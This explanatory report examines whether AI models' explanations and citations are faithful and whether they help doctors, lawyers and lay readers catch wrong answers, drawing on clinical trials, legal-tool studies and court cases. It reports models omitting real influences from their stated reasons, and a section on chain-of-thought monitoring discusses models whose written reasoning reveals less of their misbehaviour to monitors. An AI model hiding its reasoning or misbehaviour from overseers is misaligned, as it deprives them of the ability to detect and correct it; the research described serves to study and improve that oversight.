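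The figures of 10% and 23% show that a single cited fact was rarely necessary for the answer, which is partly to be expected when exam questions contain several clues. They don't mean that the other 90% or 77% of the stated reasons were false. The unmentioned hints are better evidence that models leave out real influences.

### Testing legal advice

These two studies used medical exam questions, so their figures may not apply to legal advice. But their methods would work on legal questions with some changes.

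Redundancy would be an even bigger problem in law because lawyers deliberately look for it. The tenant's lawyer might argue that the landlord missed the deadline and that, even if he met it, he cannot prove any damage to the flat. If either argument would win the whole deposit, removing one leaves the advice unchanged. A low removal score might then indicate a strong case. A researcher would have to remove all the grounds for a conclusion together before deciding that they had no effect on it.

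Legal rules are useful for testing because they often specify exactly which changes should matter. In the invented boiler claim, the model told the tenant on 10 November 2026 that he was too late because the six years had ended on 29 March. A researcher could change the date of the question to 10 February 2026 and leave everything else alone. If the model still answered that the claim was out of time, the calculation in its explanation could not have produced the answer. She could also change facts that should make no difference, such as the tenant's name or the colour of the boiler.

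A hint test might add that the tenant's brother-in-law, a solicitor, thinks he should accept the landlord's offer. This hint would be harder to judge than the ones in the medical study, because a solicitor's opinion is some evidence about the law. A model could reasonably give it weight, but the tenant should be able to see from the explanation that it did. Otherwise he might think he had two independent opinions when the model's was partly based on the solicitor's.

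### What happens behind the written reasons

Even a perfect removal score would show only which facts mattered, not how the model used them. Interpretability researchers, who study the computation inside a network, have found cases where a model's explanation doesn't match that computation. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

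That explanation would pass a removal test, because taking away either number changes the answer. It is also a sound justification, since the school method does give 95. It fails only as an account of how the model produced the answer.

A chain of thought written before the answer is more likely to describe how the model reached it than an explanation written afterwards. If a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing anything down, the text holds intermediate results that the model needs, like the working in a long multiplication. The text may have contributed little if the model could have solved the problem without it.

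Developers care about this because they read chains of thought to catch models that cheat or break rules. Monitorability is their term for how well someone can detect such behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) found that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so, and that longer reasoning made monitoring easier. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their chains of thought contained, and that further training after the initial text-prediction stage made them worse at it. This was reassuring because a model that can't control its written reasoning would struggle to hide anything in it.

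The company's more recent results are less encouraging. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how well OpenAI's models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control their written reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at solving problems without written reasoning. Some changes to the network's design also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could increase its control over its written reasoning, and so could training on text written by other models.

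Wang and colleagues acknowledge that both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but they still expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models become more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models that predict text better also tend to be better at working without written reasoning.

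OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*, also found that the model's chain of thought contained less evidence of its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI expected, according to the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

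None of this research measures whether medical or legal explanations are faithful. A chain of thought might reveal that a model was cheating on a test and still leave out the effect of a patient's remark about dreading labour. But given the findings about solving problems without written reasoning, a current model can probably answer the pregnant woman's question without writing out any steps. The steps it shows her may therefore have had little to do with its recommendation. As models improve, the same will be true of harder questions, even if their written reasons become more accurate and more useful to her obstetrician.

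She may not see the chain of thought anyway. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares the controls that AI companies offer, OpenAI gives software developers summaries of its models' reasoning and withholds the original text. Some of Anthropic's models, including Fable and Mythos, leave the reasoning out by default, and another setting replaces it with a model-written summary. Such a summary could leave out the remark about labour even if the original chain of thought mentioned it.

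## Do explanations and citations help readers catch wrong answers?

Even an incomplete summary of a model's reasoning can give the pregnant woman's obstetrician something to check. Ethicists who want doctors to engage critically with a model's reasons expect this checking to catch mistakes, and developers add citations partly for the same purpose. Researchers have tested whether explanations and citations help, mostly with doctors, by recording what people do when the model is wrong.

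### Two rates that measure reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers ask people to answer a question alone, show them the advice, and let them answer again. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, use two rates that Schemmer and colleagues developed:

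- The adoption rate is the share of people who switch to the advice, among those who were wrong at first and received correct advice.
- The resistance rate is the share of people who keep their own answer, among those who were right at first and received wrong advice.

Ideally, the adoption and resistance rates would both be 100%. A reader who accepts all advice has an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of 0%, which is extreme automation bias, while a reader who ignores all advice has the opposite rates. A high value for either rate therefore means little without the other.

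Many experiments record only people's final answers and count how many match the advice. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, this doesn't distinguish people who relied on the advice from people who already agreed with it. Suppose a model wrongly tells 100 tenants that it is too late to bring their claims, and 70 agree afterwards. If 60 of them already thought so, the model misled 10 of the 40 who were right, so the resistance rate is 75%. If only 20 already thought so, it misled 50 of the 80 who were right, so the rate is 37.5%.

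### Explanations and sources for ordinary readers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 US adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an invented model called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers randomly varied whether the answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

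| What readers saw | Readers who were correct when the model was right | Readers who were correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone helped in both cases, but adding an explanation removed most of that benefit when the model was wrong.

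The figures in the last column are very low partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. Many readers therefore probably held the wrong belief before they saw Theta's answer. The experiment didn't record readers' initial answers, so its results can't be used to calculate a resistance rate.

These results also don't imply that developers should remove explanations. If readers behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, they would be correct in 69.2% of cases with sources alone (0.9 × 73.4 + 0.1 × 31.8) and 74.2% with an explanation as well. On these figures, adding the explanation raises overall accuracy whenever the model is right more than about 57% of the time. But it also makes readers more likely to accept the model's mistakes, which matters a great deal if those mistakes are dangerous.

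Sources can expose a mistake only if people read them, and 189 of the 308 readers never clicked on one. When the model was wrong, readers who clicked were correct 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click. Readers chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway. Even readers who clicked were usually wrong when the model was, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

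Some of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One explanation put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Readers were correct 30.3% of the time when a wrong answer came with a contradictory explanation, and 16.7% when the explanation was consistent. Even with a contradictory explanation, about 70% of readers still agreed with the wrong answer. The contradictions occurred naturally, in only three of the 12 wrong explanations, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

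Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Nine of them believed its explanations at least partly reflected how it had reached its answers. The participants then tried the same questions again with follow-up requests, such as asking ChatGPT why it might be wrong. They changed their final answer in only three of 47 attempts, each time from wrong to right. The tenant could still ask the model why its answer about the boiler might be wrong, but this small study suggests that he shouldn't expect too much from doing so.

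Citations can also reassure people who don't read them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, people reported more trust in a chatbot's answers when they included citations, even randomly chosen ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors might be expected to catch more mistakes than Kim and colleagues' readers did, because they know more about the questions they face. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six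 recommendations.

Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with the planted errors averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The score covered diagnoses, reasoning and proposed next steps. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

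The average understates the effect on the flawed cases because it includes three cases without errors. If both groups scored 84.9% on those three, the second group must have scored about 61.7% on the three flawed cases to average 73.3% overall.

The trial is good evidence that doctors can miss a model's errors even if they have training and are free to ignore its recommendations. It doesn't show that they would have done better without AI, because every doctor had access to the recommendations. It also doesn't show how many errors doctors would miss in practice, where fewer than half of a model's recommendations might be seriously wrong.

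Experience may help readers catch wrong answers. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written reports of invented breast-imaging cases. Each report came with an estimate of cancer risk, and about half the estimates were deliberately wrong. Junior trainees chose the right next step in 58 of 75 cases (77.3%) when the estimate was correct, but in only 34 of 75 (45.3%) when it was wrong. Senior trainees' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%.

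When the AI rated a cancer as low risk, the junior trainees were right in 12 of 25 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when its estimate was correct. A hospital that relied on them to catch the model's mistakes would have had little protection. The senior trainees did much better, but there were only ten of them, and they read descriptions of scans rather than the scans. Two radiologists decided the right answers because the patients were invented and had no biopsies.

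Explanations do not reliably protect doctors either. *From model failure to system harm* describes an experiment with 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI system lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly protect the clinicians from its bad advice, although heat maps had helped the radiologists in Senoner's experiment. The results may differ because the systems did, since explanations can help doctors use a good system without helping them notice when a system is bad.

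In a trial with junior medical students, misleading written explanations from AI made the students less accurate, while correct ones gave no significant improvement over no explanation, according to Solan's *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students* (2026). The students may have known too little to tell the two kinds apart.

### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

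Chanda and colleagues tested whether citations help doctors who know the subject. They built a retrieval system called CORA, which answers questions about skin disease and shows passages from textbooks and clinical guidelines. Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions.

A doctor first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages. The doctor rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answer. The researchers hid the names of the textbooks and guidelines so that doctors would judge the passages by their content rather than their source's reputation.

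The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, while 498 answers stayed right and 105 stayed wrong. All the doctors saw the advice, so some of the gain could have come from thinking again. That was probably not the main cause, because all 110 corrections came in cases where CORA was right, and the doctors corrected none of their 44 wrong answers in cases where CORA was wrong too. However, those 44 cases may have been harder, and CORA's wrong answers may have kept the doctors from correcting themselves.

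The two reliance rates depended heavily on whether the doctor thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

| Doctor's view of the citations | Adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer | Resisted wrong advice after a right first answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one seemed supportive | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None seemed supportive | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
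| All cases | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

When a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, doctors who had been right gave up their own answer in 15 of 23 cases. CORA was wrong in those cases, so no passage could have shown its answer to be correct. Chanda and colleagues think a misgrounded citation, meaning a passage on the right disease or drug that lacks the evidence the answer needs, can make a wrong answer look well founded.

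The table can also make the doctors look better at judging advice than they were. When no citation seemed supportive, they resisted 92% of wrong advice, but they also rejected 66% of the correct advice that would have fixed their mistakes. When a citation seemed supportive, they switched in 77% of the cases where switching was right and 65% of those where it was wrong. They were more willing to follow CORA in general when they saw apparent support, but not much better at telling good advice from bad.

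Apparent support was still a useful clue. On questions that three doctors rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supportive passage, and 65.8% when they did not. It was sensible for doctors to give such passages some weight, but the clue was least helpful in the cases where they most needed a warning.

The resistance figures are based on very few decisions. With 23 cases, one decision moves the rate by more than four percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals are 17.2% to 52.6% for the 34.8% rate and 79.2% to 100% for the 92.0% rate. They don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be pure chance, but its size is uncertain. Many questions also went to three doctors, so one especially misleading passage could account for several of the 15 lost answers. The intervals allow for repeated decisions by the same doctor but not for repeated use of the same question.

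The figures also don't show that the citations changed the doctors' minds, because Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive passages. They asked the doctors for ratings after revealing CORA's answer, so a doctor who already found the answer convincing may have judged the passages more generously.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 48 doctors have the right answer and then receive wrong advice. Of the 24 who feel sure of their answer, 22 keep it, compared with only 8 of the 24 who feel unsure. If the sure doctors rate the passages as unsupportive and the unsure doctors rate them as supportive, the resistance rate will be 92% among those who found the passages unsupportive and 33% among those who found them supportive, even if the passages influenced no one. Confidence may have affected the real doctors' results in the same way.

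To settle this, researchers would have to choose the passages themselves. Chanda and colleagues suggest pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them, or only match the topic, or with no passages at all. Kim and colleagues randomized whether readers saw sources, and readers caught more mistakes when they did. But those sources mostly contained accurate information, and the researchers did not highlight passages that might seem to support a wrong answer, as CORA's display could.

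### Experiments that vary the explanation

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and the other three each saw GPT-4's advice in a different form: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

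Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. They scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to follow or override the advice.

The results for wrong advice only partly support this. Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning. With little or no explanation, they did so in 25.0% of cases when the brief text was otherwise correct and 30.6% when it was not. The corresponding figures for the list of five were much higher, at 63.3% and 80.0%. So step-by-step reasoning looks much safer than the list but no better than a bare diagnosis at helping radiologists catch mistakes. These figures measure agreement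 with the model, so they include radiologists who would have made the same mistake without it.

Some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant advantage for step-by-step reasoning when they looked only at cases where the advice was equally correct in every form. A separate analysis of all the cases still favoured it after adjusting for whether the advice was correct. The trial therefore shows that the form of an explanation matters, but not how much the reasoning itself helps doctors catch errors.

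Digital Health Insights (2026) describes a Nature Medicine study, led by Orson Xu, that compared how primary care doctors and lay people diagnosed skin lesions from pictures. Some saw only an AI prediction, while others also saw a model's written explanation or other information. Xu concluded that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner," as quoted in MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

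*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, reports that doctors tended to use an explanation to check their own thinking, but deferred to the model more when they saw its advice before forming a view. They deferred particularly strongly when a written explanation came first. This suggests that the obstetrician should decide what she would recommend before she reads the model's reasons. That is not a complete safeguard, since the doctors who used CORA had all recorded their own answers first.

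### Whether a reviewer improves on the model

Hospitals often present a doctor's review as protection against an AI system's mistakes. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research and quality agency, notes that this assumes people review effectively and consistently, which isn't always true. A reviewer can also do harm by rejecting good advice.

In 219 decisions, either the doctor's first answer or CORA's answer was right, but not both. CORA was right in 171 (78%). After review, the doctors were right in 141 (64%), having switched to CORA's right answer in 110 and kept their own right answer in 31. They would have done better on these questions by always accepting CORA's answer. If they adopted right answers and resisted wrong ones at the same rates, their review would beat automatic acceptance only with a system that was right in fewer than about 64% of such disagreements.

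Across all 736 decisions, CORA was right in 644 (87.5%) and the doctors who used it were right in 608 (82.6%). GPT-4 alone also did better than any of Spitzer and colleagues' groups of radiologists. In an earlier randomized trial, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. But *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another trial in which GPT-4 improved doctors' decisions about patient care.

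Some doctors think human review could make care worse. Their essay in JAMA, as described by Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also does better than the two together.

Average scores on exam-style questions count every mistake equally, but a safeguard is supposed to prevent serious harm. If the 31 right answers that doctors kept despite CORA's mistakes had concerned melanoma, and most of the correct advice they rejected had concerned mild rashes, their review could have been worthwhile. We can't tell from Chanda and colleagues' totals whether this was the case. Written cases also don't let a doctor examine a patient, ask what happened next or learn that the model has the wrong medical history. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and doesn't establish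 how large or lasting the harm is.

### Telling reviewers where to look

Reviewers might catch more errors if they knew which answers to doubt most. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 doctors trained in AI. Each doctor had six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The score averaged ratings from three models of different families.

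Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is some of the best evidence that hospitals can improve human review, because the researchers randomly assigned the warnings and both groups faced planted errors. But the true benefit could be small, and the trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light.

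The warnings gave doctors a simple reliability record and a second opinion on each case, but no account of how ChatGPT had reached its answer. They are therefore useful even when a model's explanation is unfaithful. But the warnings depend on the other models detecting the mistake, and models may detect an error planted by a researcher more easily than one they would make themselves. If all three made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the doctor would see a green light beside a wrong answer and might check it less carefully than with no light.

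Greater trust in a model's advice is poor evidence that explanations and citations help readers catch its mistakes. Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026), in *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations*, found that checking a model's cancer advice one claim at a time made clinicians trust the advice more. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists preferred a source-citing chatbot to ChatGPT and rated its recommendations correct more often (73% against 50%). Their trust may therefore have been deserved, but the comparison can't show whether the citations helped them notice mistakes. To test that, researchers would have to give the urologists wrong recommendations with convincing sources and count how many they rejected.

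## Do citations make legal answers checkable?

A model's sources should be easier to check in law than in medicine. A statement of law should rest on a statute or a decided case, and lawyers cite these precisely enough for anyone to look them up. The tenant's model cited a case for its claim that the landlord had missed a deadline. If the tenant can find that case and it supports the claim, he doesn't need to know why the model cited it.

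This works only if he can tell a good citation from a bad one, and some bad ones are much harder to spot than others.

### From invented cases to real ones that don't help

The best-known fabricated citations come from *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case. Jennifer Elrod, the chief judge of a US appeals court, recounts it in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026). A brief written with ChatGPT cited seven cases that did not exist. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which the brief attributed to a panel that included a real judge. The volume and page number it gave for *Varghese* belonged to a different case. The trial judge sanctioned two lawyers and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law,'" as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

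Anyone with access to a good case database can catch this kind of mistake by looking up the reference. A false quotation takes slightly more work to catch because the case is real, but a word search of the opinion is enough to show that the quotation is missing. In a motion before the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025), a litigant without a lawyer attributed the sentence "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery" to *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks*. *Deutsch* was about a request for an arrest warrant, and the judge could not find the sentence there or in any other case.

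A misgrounded citation can pass both checks. Lori Will, a judge of the same Delaware court, describes one in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026). The plaintiffs' side had used AI to revise a brief, and the defendants' lawyers pointed out invented citations and quotations in it. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyers filed a corrected version, in which they had removed the quotation marks from some false statements of law but kept the statements.

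The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that people who manage a company for others nearly always have a financial stake aligned with it, but that idea isn't in the opinion. The plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court that their authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced." *Perconti* is real, so a database search would find it, and the brief no longer had a quotation to search for. A reader skimming the opinion might also be satisfied, because it concerns the use of company funds for personal benefit, which is close to the brief's subject. To be sure the idea is missing, someone has to read the whole opinion and understand what it decided, because a court can adopt an idea in completely different words.

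The brief in *Fletcher* had similar problems. The court listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. One of these was that a real decision had reversed a penalty, when it had affirmed one. Elrod writes that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than fake cases.

### What legal research tools got wrong in 2024

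In early tests by Matthew Dahl and colleagues, general-purpose models gave false answers to legal questions between 58% and 82% of the time on average. Legal publishers offered retrieval as the solution, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested that claim on three commercial tools and compared them with GPT-4.

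The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the test, so that they could not pick questions after seeing the results. Eighty were general research questions, and 70, such as those about overturned cases, had answers that depended on the place or date. Twenty-two contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

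Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded. An incorrect answer contained any false information. A misgrounded answer was true, but cited a source that did not support it or did not apply. For example, an answer that correctly said the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage would be misgrounded if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case on police questioning. They called an answer incomplete if it was true but cited nothing for its main claims.

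The three tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of them. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. Ask Practical Law AI gave complete answers to fewer than 40% of the questions, which makes its lower hallucination rate less impressive. If it hallucinated on at least 17% of all the questions, more than two in five of its complete answers contained hallucinations.

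These rates describe products from 2024 and are weak evidence of how the same companies' current products perform. The definitions remain more useful because they show how a publisher can promise real citations and still mislead its customers. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it linked to a real case.

### How often models invent authorities now

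In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight versions of ChatGPT the same 92 drafting tasks, modelled on filings that had got people into trouble. Each version had been the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The researchers looked up more than 8,000 case citations and counted one as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match the volume and page.

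The rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for the GPT-4o releases of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These are shares of citations, whereas Magesh and colleagues reported shares of answers, so the two can't be compared directly. The newer study also didn't count misgrounded citations.

Even a low rate of fake citations can put a fake in many documents. Documents in the test averaged about 11 citations. If each citation in a ten-citation brief has a 6.57% chance of being fake, independently of the others, about half of such briefs will contain at least one fake. At 1.23%, about one in nine will. Fakes probably cluster in certain documents, which would make both shares lower. But Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases per document, and less famous ones, so there are more citations to check and each is harder to check.

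Models newer than GPT-5.1 may do better. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law in November and checked the statute sections they cited from memory. The 13 proprietary models invented almost none, while a group of small Thai models invented between 2.0% and 23.8% of theirs. Across all the models, most of the invented citations were to entire laws that don't exist. A country has far fewer statutes than court decisions, so this result may not apply to the kind of case the tenant's model cited. But it suggests that outright fabrication is becoming a problem of smaller models.

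### How many fakes reach the courts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Hicks reports that most involve people representing themselves and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, so people without lawyers probably account for between half and two-thirds of the cases. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group makes, so we can't conclude from this that people without lawyers are more careless than lawyers.

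*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts 100 suspected and confirmed cases of AI hallucinations and fake citations in Britain. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court, apparently after an internet search produced an AI answer.

Charlotin's figures fell during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly attributes the decline to better models and tools, and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

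Some of the fall may disappear as more decisions are found. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But the database held only about 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin therefore seems to have added more than 200 older cases since then, and the counts for recent quarters may rise in the same way.

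The database also covers only decisions in which a court addressed the problem, not every fake citation in a filing, as Charlotin explains in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*. Judges can write only about mistakes that somebody has noticed. If models now invent fewer cases but misdescribe more real ones, the count could fall even though filings misstate the law just as often.

### Can software check the citations?

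Liu and colleagues also tested whether models can catch these mistakes. They took 1,000 excerpts from real appeal briefs written before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. The errors included citations to nonexistent or wrong cases, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and false accounts of what the court decided. The researchers added 300 statements earlier models had generated about what particular cases held. They ran the models on 390 of the 1,300 entries in this collection, which they called LePhantomCite.

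| System | Share of errors it found | Share of its warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 with legal and web search | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with legal and web search | 62.8% | 76.1% |

For every 100 errors, GPT-5 with search would find about 84 but raise about 122 false alarms. Claude would find about 63 and raise about 20 false alarms. A law clerk with plenty of time might prefer GPT-5, but a busy one might start to ignore its warnings. In ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer than in this test, a larger share of the warnings would be false.

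With search, GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the false accounts of a decision, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the low result for page numbers to limited access. Page numbers for many cases are available only through Westlaw and LexisNexis, and about a fifth of the opinions that the systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

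Better access would solve only part of the problem. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave 14 model set-ups the text of the cited page and asked whether it supported the claim. When the citation led to an unrelated case, the models caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When Verma changed only the page number within the right case, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models tended to accept a page because it was on the right topic, much as doctors using CORA accepted passages about the right disease.

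The models Verma tested showed the same trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. On court opinions, GPT-4o flagged 60.6% of the wrong pages but also 34.9% of the good citations. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 4.1% of the good citations but just 36.5% of the wrong pages. Legal analysts who reviewed a sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time, so some of the "wrong" pages may have supported the claim well enough, but the disagreements are too few to explain why the models missed so many.

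### What a correct citation proves

If the tenant looks up the case in his model's answer and finds that it exists and matches the model's description, he still doesn't know whether it is good law. Lawyers check this with a citator, a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned or weakened a decision. Hicks notes that citators usually come with paid subscriptions.

A reader can miss the problem even after checking the cited case in a citator. In one of Magesh and colleagues' examples, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned. But the answer relied on that case's description of an older case, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A reader could have confirmed that *Reynolds* had not been overturned and that it described *Casey*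 as the answer said, and still have got the law wrong.

Correct citations also don't show which cases the model left out. Suppose courts have decided 13 cases about landlords who missed this deadline, and tenants recovered the whole deposit in five and only part of it in the other eight. If the model cites only those five, the tenant can confirm every claim by reading the cases and still badly overestimate his chances of recovering the whole deposit. One omitted ruling against him from a higher court might matter more than all five.

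Lawyers have a duty to tell the court about binding authority against their client, but no such duty protects the tenant when he asks a model. Even if he asks for the best cases against him and looks them up, he won't know whether the list is complete. The strongest models also make such mistakes when they draft for lawyers. According to Hicks, tests found that AI-written briefs sometimes dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

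### Who has to do the checking

In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the English High Court said that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before they advise a client or address a court. The duty also applies when they rely on other people's research. In a case heard alongside *Ayinde*, a solicitor had relied on his client's AI research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. So if the tenant hires a lawyer and hands over the model's answer, the lawyer must check it.

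When the person filing a document doesn't check it, the opponent and the court have to, and the opponent may not do it either. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), Nimat Shahid had asked a Georgia court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband's side had not properly notified her of the case. The husband's lawyer cited fictitious cases in opposing her request, and the trial court repeated two of them in its order against her, according to *Georgia court confronts lawyers' apparent use of AI* (Freed, 2025).

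A lawyer had apparently drafted the order for the judge, which is common practice in many US state courts (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)*, 2025). This makes the mistake easier to understand but no less serious. The judge's reasons should have told Shahid why she lost and helped her decide whether to appeal, but some of them rested on cases that nobody could read.

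Shahid appealed, and the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined the husband's lawyer $2,500. The outcome was good for her, but she needed an appeal to get a hearing based on real law.

Checking citations can also cost almost as much as the dispute is worth. Suppose the landlord sends the tenant a model-written argument with 20 citations, and a lawyer needs 15 minutes to check each one. That is five hours of work, or £1,000 at £200 an hour. The deposit in dispute may be only £1,200. The landlord could produce another 20 citations in a few minutes.

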